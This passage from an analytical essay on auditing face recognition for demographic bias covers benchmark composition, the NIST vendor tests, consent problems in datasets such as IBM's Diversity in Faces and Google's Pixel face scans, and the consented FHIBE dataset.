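The imbalance that Buolamwini and Gebru criticised is still common. In *SynthFaces*, a paper that introduces a synthetic face dataset, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) measured the racial mix of five standard recognition benchmarks. White faces appeared in 63% to 88% of the pairs, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 66% for Labeled Faces in the Wild, one of the best-known benchmarks, and 88% for AgeDB-30, which tests recognition across a 30-year age difference. Labeled Faces in the Wild was also 75% male.

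These figures are estimates, because a classifier assigned race from the photographs and will have made mistakes, but they would have to be very wrong to change the overall picture. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, one system that Karpukhin and colleagues tested was 99.3% accurate overall, yet missed matches for its worst-served racial group at 2.2 times the overall rate. The ratio is noisy because the system made so few errors, but someone who saw only the overall accuracy would not know to check for a possible disparity.

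### Cricketers from the Global South

In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues tried to fill a geographical gap by downloading photographs of 6,579 cricketers from ESPNcricinfo's player pages. Just over half the players came from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, which they counted as the Global South. The rest came from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, which they counted as the Global North. With only one photograph per player, they could not test recognition, so they tested how well five systems guessed gender. The table shows how often each system was right.

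| System | Men, Global South | Women, Global North | Women, Global South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 98.9% | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| Amazon | 98.8% | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Face++ | 99.8% | 89.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepFace (open source) | 99.9% | 76.0% | 26.3% |
| Libfaceid (open source) | 98.5% | 30.3% | 15.2% |

Every system did worse on women from the Global South than on women from the Global North. The high scores for men are weak evidence that the systems can tell men from women, since software that answered "male" every time would score 100% on men. Because men make up 86% of the photographs, that software would be 86% accurate overall, only slightly below Libfaceid's 87.5%.

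When Jaiswal and colleagues ran the same systems on CelebSET, Face++ guessed the right gender 99% of the time. An auditor who used only CelebSET would have had no reason to expect 61% accuracy for women cricketers from the Global South. Geography may not fully explain the gap, because on a set of portraits of Indian volunteers, Amazon's software was right 98.6% of the time and Microsoft's made no mistakes. The photographs could also differ, or athletes could look different from other people.

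Image quality could even reverse an accuracy gap between men and women. After Jaiswal and colleagues added colour noise to the photographs, Face++ correctly classified 85% of the women from the Global North but only 60% of the men.

The label "Global South" is also broader than the data. The benchmark has 369 women from the four Global South teams, of whom 187 are Indian and only 39 Bangladeshi. It includes nobody from Latin America, and it groups its only African team with the Global North. As Jaiswal and colleagues note, professional athletes are also mostly young.

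Their ethics statement says they collected no private information, but does not mention asking the players. They share a gender-balanced part of the collection with researchers on request. To show how someone could misuse such a collection, they trained a model to guess a player's country from the face. The best version was right for about 90% of unaltered photographs. They warn that governments have used this kind of guessing mainly for surveillance, and they did not release the code.

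### Brazilian politicians who stated their own race

The benchmark in *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, August 2026) solves two problems that the cricketers' photographs could not. It tests recognition, and its racial labels come from the people pictured. They are candidates for office in Brazil, who declare their race to the electoral court using the categories of the national census. One category, *parda*, is chosen by 45% of Brazilians and has no exact equivalent in American or European classifications. An auditor who sorted Brazilians into Black and White would have no suitable category for almost half of them.

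The reference database holds the official portraits of 70,861 people. The probe images are 547,519 frames from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians. Many are blurred or badly lit, or show a face turned away from the camera. Diano and colleagues deliberately kept these images because real systems have to handle them. They tested one widely used type of model and divided the frames by difficulty. With no threshold, the model ranked the right person first for 99.97% of the easy frames, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.1% of the hard ones. Differences between racial groups were small on the easy and medium frames. On the hard ones, the model did best on White politicians, somewhat worse on Black and *parda* politicians, and worst on Indigenous politicians and those in the census category "yellow", which covers people of East Asian descent.

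The audit counted a frame as hard if software gave it a low similarity score against the same person's portrait. This is a problem because recognition depends on the same kind of score, so poor results on the hard frames were close to guaranteed. Dividing the frames this way could also hide unfairness. If the software gave low scores to more frames of Black politicians, those frames would count as hard, and the results for the easy frames would look equal across races.

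The findings for the smallest groups are also unstable. Indigenous politicians had among the lowest scores on hard frames when everyone was in the database, but the highest accuracy of any group in a second test, when some people were missing from it. If the politicians matched the census's racial proportions, the benchmark would include only about 31 Indigenous people and 20 in the "yellow" category, too few to draw firm conclusions about either group.

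Self-declared race can also be wrong. Diano and colleagues note that electoral quotas and public campaign funding may influence what candidates declare. Still, with self-declared race, no stranger or classifier has to guess a person's race from their face.

A university ethics committee approved the project, and the researchers blurred bystanders and restricted the data to academic use. They obtained written consent from the politicians whose pictures appear in the paper, but do not report obtaining it from the thousands of others. As elected officials, the politicians chose public life and expect to appear on video, but the audit used their faces for a purpose unrelated to their office.

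### Millions of photographs from government files

Many people cited *Gender Shades* as evidence against face recognition, which it had not tested. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested whether recognition software had similar gaps. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, several thousand times as many people as in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark.

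The photographs came from four sets of US government records: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures of travellers crossing the border. NIST says that the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied them, and that none came from social media or surveillance video. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that the researchers used 1.6 million FBI mugshots for the database searches.

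In the immigration portraits, false matches were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, which fits the idea that the faces in the training data affect error rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and old people. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. The celebrity and parliamentary benchmarks could not have shown this because they had no category for American Indians.

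Missed matches followed a different pattern, which depended on the photographs. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches of any racial group. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since police photograph suspects with equipment and lighting set up to suit all skin colours, while border officers are in a hurry. They caution that the mugshot result might instead reflect the time between arrests. Either way, two auditors who each had only one of the sets could have reached opposite conclusions.

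In database searches, many algorithms falsely matched Black women more often than other groups. But for a few developers' algorithms, including one of the most accurate, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, and an average over all 189 algorithms would not describe the one a particular police force had bought.

The industry replied that the rates were low in any case. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for White men, and adds that companies are less likely to sell the worst algorithms. A rate of 0.1% is low for unlocking a phone, but the errors add up in a database search. If comparisons were independent and the threshold stayed the same, a Black woman searched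 against 1,000 photographs of other Black women would have a 63% chance of at least one false match, compared with about 10% for a White man searched against 1,000 photographs of other White men. However, operators can set a stricter threshold for searches.

### How the choice of strangers changes the result

Testers measure false matches by comparing photographs of different people, and the number they find depends heavily on which people they pair. A young Korean woman and an elderly Polish man, for example, are easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues cite a Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as pairing strangers at random.

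In its current one-to-one tests, NIST compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is closer to what an impostor with a stolen passport would attempt. The two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups, and few other testers could fill that many.

In the current database searches, the difficulty is instead that the groups differ in size. In slides from December 2025, NIST describes a reference database of 349,746 people and probe images of 654,431 people, in eight groups by sex and region of birth. The largest group in the database is almost nine times the size of the smallest. NIST warns that this imbalance affects the false positive identification rate (FPIR), and highlights cases in which the FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women.

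A rough correction is possible if most false matches are with people of the same sex and region, and if the number of false matches rises in proportion to the number of such people on file. The last column below shows each ratio divided by the group's relative size.

| Women born in | Number in the database | FPIR relative to Eastern Europe | After allowing for group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 1 | 1 |
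| East Asia | 94,115 | about 200 | about 60 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | about 19 | about 50 |

On these assumptions, most of the difference between the East Asian and West African figures comes from who is in the database. Both groups still fare far worse than Eastern European women. The correction would not suit every algorithm, since some produce false positives at about the same rate regardless of database size. In another case that NIST highlights, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

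### Whom the government's photographs represent

A sample of millions of faces can still be unrepresentative. Mugshots resemble the databases that police forces search because police selected the people in both. If officers arrest one group more often than its behaviour warrants, that group will be over-represented in both the test and the database. Mugshots are therefore a poor match for the people who walk past a camera, even though they match the people on file well. They are also much clearer than most pictures of a crime. Grother and colleagues used no surveillance video, and state that their report does not capture gaps that might appear in such images.

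The travel and immigration photographs are labeled with country of birth but not race. To use country of birth as a proxy for race, Grother and colleagues limited their analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. NIST still follows this approach, leaving out countries such as France, Britain and the United States. The results for West Africans therefore come from people born in countries such as Nigeria and Ghana, and may or may not hold for Black people born in London or Chicago. The labels are also coarse, since Nigeria alone has many ethnic groups and NIST has no data to separate them.

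### What keeping the images secret protects

NIST's rule that developers never receive the test images matters more for mugshots than for photographs of film stars. If arrest photographs leaked, people could be linked to them for the rest of their lives, even if no court ever convicted them. The 2019 test had 99 developers, so handing out the images would have created 99 more places from which they could leak. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), the NIST annex that describes the mugshots, illustrates them with simulated examples, and the more recent slides use photographs of NIST staff in place of those of visa applicants.

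Secrecy also protects an audit's result, because a developer with even a few of the test photographs could train on them and change the score. Jaiswal and colleagues retrained DeepFace on 16 of their photographs, one of a man and one of a woman from each team. On other players, its accuracy for women from the Global South rose from 30% to 89%, while its accuracy for men from the same teams fell from 100% to 91%. Similar retraining with 32 photographs also improved its results on other benchmarks, so the retraining had some general use. Developers could train on CelebSET too, because anyone can download the collection it came from, and Raji and colleagues expect it to become obsolete for that reason.

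Since 2017, NIST has given developers of one-to-one software their results by demographic group. Without seeing the test photographs, a developer can learn, for example, that its product fails on elderly women. Grother and colleagues did not retrain any algorithm on the government's photographs or invite developers to do so.

### People who could not refuse

The government obtained these photographs without informed consent, even if a form gave some notice, and keeping them secret does not change that. A person under arrest cannot refuse a mugshot, and someone who needs a visa can avoid the photograph only by giving up the trip. The agencies took the pictures for law enforcement, travel and immigration, and later supplied them for testing commercial software. Celebrities and legislators did not agree to the use of their photographs in audits either, but they did choose public careers.

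In NIST's defence, the government already held the photographs, and the tests added no one to a police database. Many of the people pictured also belong to the groups that false matches hurt most, so they could benefit if developers fix the errors. That benefit is uncertain, however, and companies also gain, because they can use a good NIST result to sell more face recognition to the agencies that took the pictures.

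The defence of reusing existing photographs is strongest for small groups. An auditor would need about 3,000 American Indian volunteers to show that the false match rate for that group was below 0.1%, and many might reasonably refuse to give their photographs to a government laboratory. A possible compromise would be to let visa applicants opt out of testing with no effect on their application. The people who stayed in might differ from those who opted out, but NIST could report how many had opted out from each country, which would at least show where the sample had become less reliable.

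## Harms of collecting diverse faces

One more copy of a public portrait does little harm to a celebrity or legislator. In 2018 and 2019, three companies looked for varied faces among people who were more vulnerable. IBM took about a million photographs from Flickr, contractors for Google scanned people's faces in American cities, and the Chinese company CloudWalk made a deal to obtain images of Zimbabweans' faces. Like an auditor, each company had reason to want varied faces, because face software worked worse on people with darker skin. But none of them was running an audit, so it is unclear how much of the harm an audit would also cause.

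### A million photographs from Flickr

IBM's researchers wanted to help others check how varied a collection of faces is. They took about a million photographs from a collection of about 100 million uploaded by Flickr users, which Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, had released in 2014. *Diversity in Faces* (2019), which introduced IBM's dataset, lists the researchers' measurements and labels for each face, including the distances between features, symmetry, skin colour, and likely age and gender. Software did most of the labelling, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use.

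IBM did not ask the people in the photographs for permission, and in many cases nobody could have. Two men from Illinois later found their pictures in the dataset and sued. According to *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in one of the lawsuits, the dataset included 61 photographs that one of them had uploaded and 24 from the other. The second man photographed people on the streets of Chicago and does not know most of their names, so he could not have passed on a request for permission to most of them even if IBM had asked him.

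IBM gave the dataset free to researchers who filled in a questionnaire and agreed to use the data only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone. In February 2019 two people working for Microsoft downloaded it. One was a contractor designing a benchmark to compare face recognition products, including one that Microsoft was thinking of buying. That purpose seems to conflict with IBM's terms, and of the three cases, it comes closest to an audit. He ran Microsoft's software on some of the pictures but stopped using them because they were low quality and looked nothing like passport or licence photographs. The other, an intern, needed several pictures of the same person. She looked through the dataset for about half an hour and found that it did not have them.

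The intern's problem would have stopped most auditors of face recognition. Testing recognition requires identity labels, and *Diversity in Faces* describes none, so its million faces, collected in the name of fairness, were close to useless for that purpose. The dataset was of some use elsewhere. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists two 2019 studies that used it, including one on whether a method for protecting privacy treats groups equally.

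### The Illinois lawsuits

IBM had to measure the faces to find out how diverse they were, and Illinois law protects such measurements. Since 2008, the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to inform people and get their written permission before collecting a scan of their face geometry. The complaint against IBM, *Vance v. International Business Machines Corporation*, compares face geometry to a fingerprint.

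Illinois residents sued IBM, FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2020. A judge let most of the claims against IBM go ahead, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports. The cases against IBM and FaceFirst later ended by agreement between the parties, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Microsoft and Amazon won without a trial.

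The claims against Google lasted longest. A court dismissed them in March 2024, but part of an amended complaint survived in December 2024, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*. Google settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms.

None of the five cases ended with a ruling on whether a company may measure people's faces for fairness research without asking them. Microsoft won because its workers had downloaded the data in Washington and New York, and the Illinois law does not apply to conduct outside the state. The judge also found no evidence that Microsoft had profited from the plaintiffs' biometric data. He did not need to decide whether the company should have had their permission. These outcomes show how hard it is for people in a dataset to get a remedy from a company they never dealt with, but they do not amount to approval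 of the practice.

### Copies that outlast a withdrawal

The Microsoft case also shows how quickly an owner loses track of a dataset. The contractor could not remember where he had saved his copy. He had deleted the virtual machines he worked on, but Microsoft could not confirm whether or where its systems had stored the data. The company found the intern's copy on a server in New York. The contractor and the intern had both soon decided that the pictures were no use, but each had created at least one copy that IBM had no practical way to delete.

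Microsoft withdrew its MS-Celeb-1M dataset in 2019. The dataset held 8.2 million pictures labelled by identity, according to *Diversity in Faces*. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that copies and derived versions stayed online and that researchers kept using them.

Test data are no safer in this respect, because a file of 400 faces is even easier to copy than a file of a million. Once an auditor shares the images, no one's right to withdraw can be guaranteed, because deleting the original photograph leaves other people's copies in place. Testers can avoid this problem by not releasing the images, as NIST does.

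### Five dollars for a face scan

In 2019 Google was developing the Pixel 4, a phone that owners could unlock with their faces. The company told Android Authority and other outlets that it wanted this feature to protect "as wide a range of people as possible". It needed 3-D scans of varied faces, and workers supplied by the staffing firm Randstad gave people $5 gift cards in exchange for scans.

According to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019), the New York Daily News reported in October 2019 that workers collecting face scans for Google had daily quotas and orders to give priority to people with dark skin. Their managers also encouraged them to approach homeless people, who one former worker said were the least likely to talk to the media. Wong (2019), in *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*, adds that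 some workers passed the scan off as a "selfie game".

The people scanned for Google signed an agreement, but Fortune's *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces* (2019) reports that the right to use their faces was buried in legal disclaimers and that many said afterwards they had not known it was there. Signing under those conditions is not informed consent.

The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019) reports that Atlanta officials asked Google for an explanation. Google opened an investigation. Accounts differ on who gave the orders. Some workers told the Daily News that Google managers had told them to target homeless people, while Android Authority reports that the instructions to deceive people came from Randstad.

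Most of the coverage repeats what unnamed workers told one newspaper. Their story is more believable because several of them admitted to their own deception. The scans are not in doubt, because two technology sites had reported the gift cards in July, according to Vice's *Google Is Investigating Why It Trained Facial Recognition on Dark-Skinned Homeless People*.

Google wanted the scans to improve a product, but a homeless man who thinks he is playing a game is deceived just as badly if his scan is used in a test. The quotas do depend on the purpose. A company that needs thousands of faces before a phone goes on sale has a reason to hurry people through a form, while a tester who needs a few hundred has time to explain it.

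### CloudWalk and the faces of Zimbabwe

In spring 2018 CloudWalk signed an agreement with Zimbabwe's government for a mass face recognition system. The government wanted the system for its police and security services, and CloudWalk wanted African faces to train its software on. Yao Zhiqiang, a research director at the company, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that technology for Black faces had to differ considerably from technology for Asian faces. According to *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, a U.S. sanctions notice from December 2021, the agreement required Zimbabwe to send images from its surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China.

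Zimbabwe's government consulted neither the public nor parliament about this, according to Travers's *Algorithmic Coloniality*, a 2024 study based on documents and on interviews and surveys of Zimbabwean experts. Travers also cites the argument that people's faces served as currency for technology the government could not otherwise afford.

Raji and colleagues cite this deal in *Saving Face*. Many later accounts state as fact that Zimbabwe handed over the data, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the agreement. In a January 2026 essay, *Capturing the Face*, Zheng traces the claim mainly to an interview with Yao that Global Times has since deleted. But in May 2018, Biometric Update summarised what appears to be the same interview in *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*, and reported that CloudWalk was still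 training on faces it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database.

*China's Digital Silk Road Is Looking More Like an Iron Curtain* (Prasso, 2019) reports that the deal stalled after the government learned that facial data would go to China and asked for a discount. "We were just giving away our data," said Shingi Magada, a consultant who had helped broker the deal. By his account, the government objected to the price, not to the loss of its citizens' privacy.

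Later writers have not settled whether Zimbabwe sent the data to CloudWalk. Travers reports that domestic and foreign media have confirmed a transfer of huge amounts of biometric data, but also cites a study suggesting that the arrangement stalled. One expert told Travers that evidence was emerging that CloudWalk had trained on the data, but did not describe that evidence. Zheng treats the collection as fact in one part of her essay, but stresses in another how little evidence supports it. The Treasury describes what the agreement required, but does not state that Zimbabwe sent anything. The fairest reading is that the government promised its citizens' faces to a foreign company without asking them, and that nobody has publicly shown that the company received them.

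### What Zimbabweans said about sharing their data

Baker's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* reports what some Zimbabweans thought of biometric voter registration and a planned national digital ID. Researchers for The Engine Room, a non-profit organisation, held seven interviews and six focus groups in March and April 2019. The participants included farmworkers, activists, sex workers and members of a transgender rights group. The researchers warn against treating the answers as representative.

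Most people worried that the government might use or share their data without their consent. A few said they would trust the request if it came in a proper government office and not from someone at the door. People's fears about sharing depended on what they had to hide and from whom. Activists did not want political parties to have their data. Sex workers, gay and transgender people, and people living with HIV feared that their data would be shared between the government, the police, some charities and churches.

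The farmworkers did not trust the government either, but they depended on aid. "We just give them our data for survival," one said. Baker concludes that someone who must choose between starvation and handing over data cannot give meaningful informed consent.

Nobody asked these people whether they would let their faces be used in a bias test, so the study cannot show how many would agree. It does suggest that a promise about the first use of a photograph would not reassure people who mainly fear later uses. It also suggests that a payment that looks modest to an auditor may be hard for a hungry person to refuse, a problem the $5 gift cards in Atlanta also raise.

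### The case against being included

Some critics object to the goal of including more diverse faces, rather than to how companies got them. Nabil Hassein, a programmer, argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people have no reason to support technology that makes it easier for the state to recognise and watch them. Zoé Samudzi made a similar case in *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep It That Way* (2019). Anna Lauren Hoffmann extended the criticism to data projects more widely in *Terms of Inclusion* (2021), arguing that including people in a system can make it look fairer while leaving power with those who already had it.

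CloudWalk's record is good evidence for this view. The Treasury says the company developed software to track Tibetans and Uyghurs and to alert the authorities when too many of them gather in one place. Such software does more harm to Uyghurs when it recognises them more accurately. In Zimbabwe, informants in Travers's study, whom Zheng quotes, said the cameras targeted opposition politicians, civil society leaders and people who discussed politics on social media. Fixing the software's errors on dark skin would help the government find its critics.

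EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* argues that systems that perform better on dark-skinned people give Chinese companies an advantage over Western competitors. Governments that would not have bought a less accurate system may therefore buy one.

In *Being "Seen" vs. "Mis-Seen"* (2022), Alice Xiang gives the main reply, which is that software still scans the faces of people left out of the data and is more likely to mistake them for somebody else. Xiang later led work on FHIBE, a dataset of images of people who consented and were paid.

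One of Zheng's own examples supports Xiang. During the pandemic, many African residents of Guangzhou, CloudWalk's home city, were ineligible for the health app that controlled movement around the city, and were locked out of flats and shops as a result. This was a failure of registration rather than face recognition, but it shows that a system can harm people who are missing from it.

### Which errors would inclusion fix?

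Hassein and Xiang are often right about different errors. The National Physical Laboratory's results for the British police software make it possible to distinguish these errors.

At the strict threshold of 0.90, the software's only errors were missed matches, and it missed Black people most often. If it found them as reliably as it found Asian people, the police would get about 110 more correct identifications per 1,000 searches for Black people in the database. Some of those people would be dangerous, and their victims may well be Black too. But if the police already arrest Black people too readily, much of the improvement would make unfair policing more efficient. Hassein's argument is strong here, because a missed match gives the person some protection.

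At the looser threshold of 0.80, the errors that matter are false matches, and Black people had far more of them than White people. Xiang's reply is convincing here, because poor recognition protects nobody when it gives an investigator the name of someone who merely looks similar.

Lower error rates could still leave people worse off if they encouraged the police to use the software more. If an improvement halved the rate of false matches and the police responded by running three times as many searches, the number of false matches would rise by half. Whether police forces behave this way depends on budgets and rules, and cannot be learned from a more diverse dataset.

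### Measuring errors without fixing them

An audit does not have to lead to better software. The high rate of false matches for Black women in the British police test is as useful to a campaigner who wants the police to stop using the system as to an engineer who wants to repair it. Measuring that rate required images of Black women's faces. Someone who shares all of Hassein's aims might therefore refuse to be in a training set but agree to be in a test set.

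An auditor does not control how a company uses the results. After *Gender Shades*, all three companies it audited released software that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women. An audit of a system that tracks dissidents could likewise help its maker improve it, even if the test images stayed secret. The objection to inclusion therefore applies to some audits too, most clearly those where the only likely response is a better product for the same customer. An auditor who expects that response has a good reason not to run the test.

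Xiang's argument justifies collecting only enough faces to find out who is being misidentified, which takes far fewer than IBM took. Even ruling out error rates above 0.1% in each of six groups would take about 18,000 people, less than 2% of the number of pictures in Diversity in Faces. With a few hundred volunteers, as in the British police test, a tester can pay each person properly, explain the risks and answer questions.

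Including fewer people in a test set does not necessarily reduce the risk to each of them, because a recognition test needs the identity labels that IBM's dataset lacked. If both datasets leaked, a person in the test set could be at greater risk than a stranger in the background of a Flickr photograph.

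## Datasets of paid, consenting people

An auditor can avoid using strangers' photographs by paying people to provide pictures of their faces. Meta did this for its two Casual Conversations datasets, which consist of videos of people talking to a camera. The 2021 version has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities, and the 2023 version has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Participants stated their age and gender, and those in the 2023 version also stated their language and any disability. Annotators judged skin tone from the videos.

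People in the 2023 videos mostly sit indoors and face the camera, with only their head and shoulders in view. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) criticises this lack of variety and adds that Meta gives no details of how it obtained consent. The paper's own dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Sony AI, the electronics company's research arm, spent about three years making it and released it for free in November 2025. Developers can use it to test many kinds of image software, from face verification to programs that trace the outline of a body.

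### How Sony AI asked for consent

Sony AI hired data vendors, companies that recruit people online for small paid tasks. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that vendors had to send Sony their advertisements and planned pay rates before starting. Vendors could not reward participants for recruiting friends. They also could not help anyone sign up, beyond basic technical support, because a helper might rush people past the consent form.

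Participants agreed to the public release of their faces and of details such as their age and ancestry, and to the use of their faces as biometric data. If a photograph showed two people, both had to sign. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) lists the risks that Sony told them about. Strangers might use the pictures to make deepfakes, to pose as the participant online, or for commercial or political purposes. Nobody explained these risks to the people in Atlanta who thought they were playing a "selfie game" for Google.

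All the project's documents were in English, so participants had to answer two out of three multiple-choice language questions correctly. One question in the bank asked for a word similar in meaning to "significant". Passing shows a basic vocabulary, but a participant may still not understand what others could do with images of their face once anyone can download them.

Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag do not give a reason for excluding the four states, but the most likely one is legal risk, since IBM, Microsoft and others faced legal trouble in Illinois over *Diversity in Faces*. About a quarter of Americans live in these four states and so could not join. Sony accepted residents of the European Union and wrote its form to comply with EU data protection law.

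### What Sony published about each person

Participants described themselves, so nobody had to guess their ancestry from a photograph. Sony AI asked for pronouns in place of gender identity, because people usually share their pronouns in public, while gender identity can be dangerous to disclose. It asked for ancestry because racial categories differ from country to country. (One list in the datasheet also includes gender identity and biological sex among the details collected, which conflicts with the published paper.)

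Sony AI also asked participants about their height and weight and, optionally, about disability and pregnancy. To protect privacy, it published only totals for these answers. Auditors therefore can't use FHIBE to check whether software fails disabled people more often, even though Sony AI has some of the data needed to do so.

Sony AI used an image generator to paint over people in the background, who had not consented, along with number plates and identity documents, and reviewers checked the results. About 10% of the photographs needed some painting. According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), the team considered blurring but thought painting protected privacy better. A person whose face is blurred can still be recognised by a tattoo or birthmark. The painting made no significant difference to the results on four tasks, including finding faces, but Xiang and colleagues do not report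 the same check for face verification.

### Why most of the photographs were thrown away

Sony AI released just over a third of the photographs it collected. The table's figure for other reasons is what is left after subtracting the published numbers. It includes photographs that Sony AI removed at random from groups that had more than needed.

| | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Collected from vendors | 28,703 |
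| Rejected for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules | 6,868 |
| Rejected for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed because someone else might have submitted them | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | 1,814 |
| **Released** | **10,318** |

Even in a project built around consent, one in five photographs failed because of paperwork. The suspicious photographs, which are more troubling, showed 1,718 people, almost as many as the finished dataset contains. Some probably came from participants who had copied other people's pictures from the internet to earn money. Reviewers searched for copies online and looked for clues such as a landmark that did not fit the stated location.

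Sony AI then took a random sample of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, searched more thoroughly, and removed the 14 it found online. If the same rate applies to the people outside the sample, FHIBE still contains roughly 30 to 85 people whose pictures a similar search would find. Some of them may have posted a photograph themselves and later sent it to Sony, which would be legitimate, but others may not know they are in the dataset.

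An identity check could have caught many of the impostors. But according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025), the project did not ask for documents such as driving licences, in order to protect participants' privacy. This spared honest participants an intrusion but made it easier for dishonest ones to submit pictures they had taken from other people.

Good pay may also have attracted fraud. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to pose as them. The pictures that Sony AI excluded were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. The finished dataset has too few older people and too few lighter-skinned people, so the fraud checks probably made it less balanced.

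### What it cost

The photographs cost Sony AI nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was roughly $74 per released photograph, or $383 per person. These figures exclude pay for the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project over two to three years, many of them part-time. GeoDE, a geographically diverse collection of photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image, excluding researchers' time.

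An audit of face recognition could cost less than FHIBE because it does not need detailed outlines of bodies and clothing. But it might need many more people. For example, ruling out error rates above 0.1% in six groups requires about 18,000. If each person cost as much to recruit as in FHIBE (about $156, counting the discarded photographs) and the fixed costs stayed the same, the audit would cost about $3.3 million. A large company or a government could afford that, but most outside auditors could not, which helps explain why they keep using existing photographs.

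### Face verification and hairstyles

Xiang and colleagues tested three freely available face verification models: FaceNet, ArcFace and CurricularFace. For each group, they set the match threshold so that the model accepted 0.1% of pairs of photographs of different people, then measured how many pairs of the same person it accepted. All three models did worse on people who use she/her pronouns.

The detailed labels suggested that people who use she/her pronouns were harder for the models to match because their hairstyles changed more from one photograph to the next. Earlier benchmarks did not record enough detail to show this. Xiang and colleagues argue that a developer could respond by making the software less sensitive to hairstyles, without collecting more faces from groups that are already heavily watched. If they are right, more information about a few people can sometimes replace photographs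 of many.

Hairstyle may not explain the whole gap, though. Someone who changes her hair between photographs may also have changed her make-up, or the photographs may be further apart in time. How thresholds are set also matters. If the software gives different members of a group high similarity scores, that group needs a stricter threshold to keep false matches at 0.1%, so it has more misses. Part of the apparent difficulty in recognising the same woman twice could therefore be difficulty in telling women apart, which would appear as extra false matches if everybody had the same threshold.

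The results also do not cover any product that a police force might buy. The three models date from 2015 to 2020. ArcFace and CurricularFace were trained on a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, the scraped dataset that Microsoft withdrew, so even a test on consenting people relies on software built from scraped photos of others.

On other tasks, models tended to do best on younger people, people with lighter skin and people with Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and people with African ancestry. But there were many exceptions. RetinaFace, a face detector, did worst on a group of lighter-skinned people with African ancestry who use he/him pronouns, while MTCNN, another face detector, did worst on a group with European ancestry.

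FHIBE and FACET, a benchmark of licensed photographs whose subjects did not give consent, gave opposite results in a test of software that detects people in photographs. Accuracy was higher for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that one model's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and that it had no significant gap between skin tones among photographs that showed most of the body. An auditor with only one of the benchmarks could have blamed skin tone for what was mainly a difference in poses.

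### Whom FHIBE represents

The table shows where the pictures in FHIBE and Casual Conversations come from. For comparison, it includes estimates for COCO, a widely used collection of photographs scraped from the web.

| Region | FHIBE | Casual Conversations, 2021 | Casual Conversations, 2023 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 0% | 49.8% | 11.4% |
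| Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 0% | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 100% | 7.7% | 48.3% |

FHIBE supplies many of the photographs from Africa that scraped collections lack. But it overrepresents Africa, which has less than a fifth of the world's population, and it does not match the people any particular system will affect. It has about 450 photographs from Europe, showing perhaps 90 people. By the rule of three, software that made no mistakes on those 90 people could still have an error rate above 3%.

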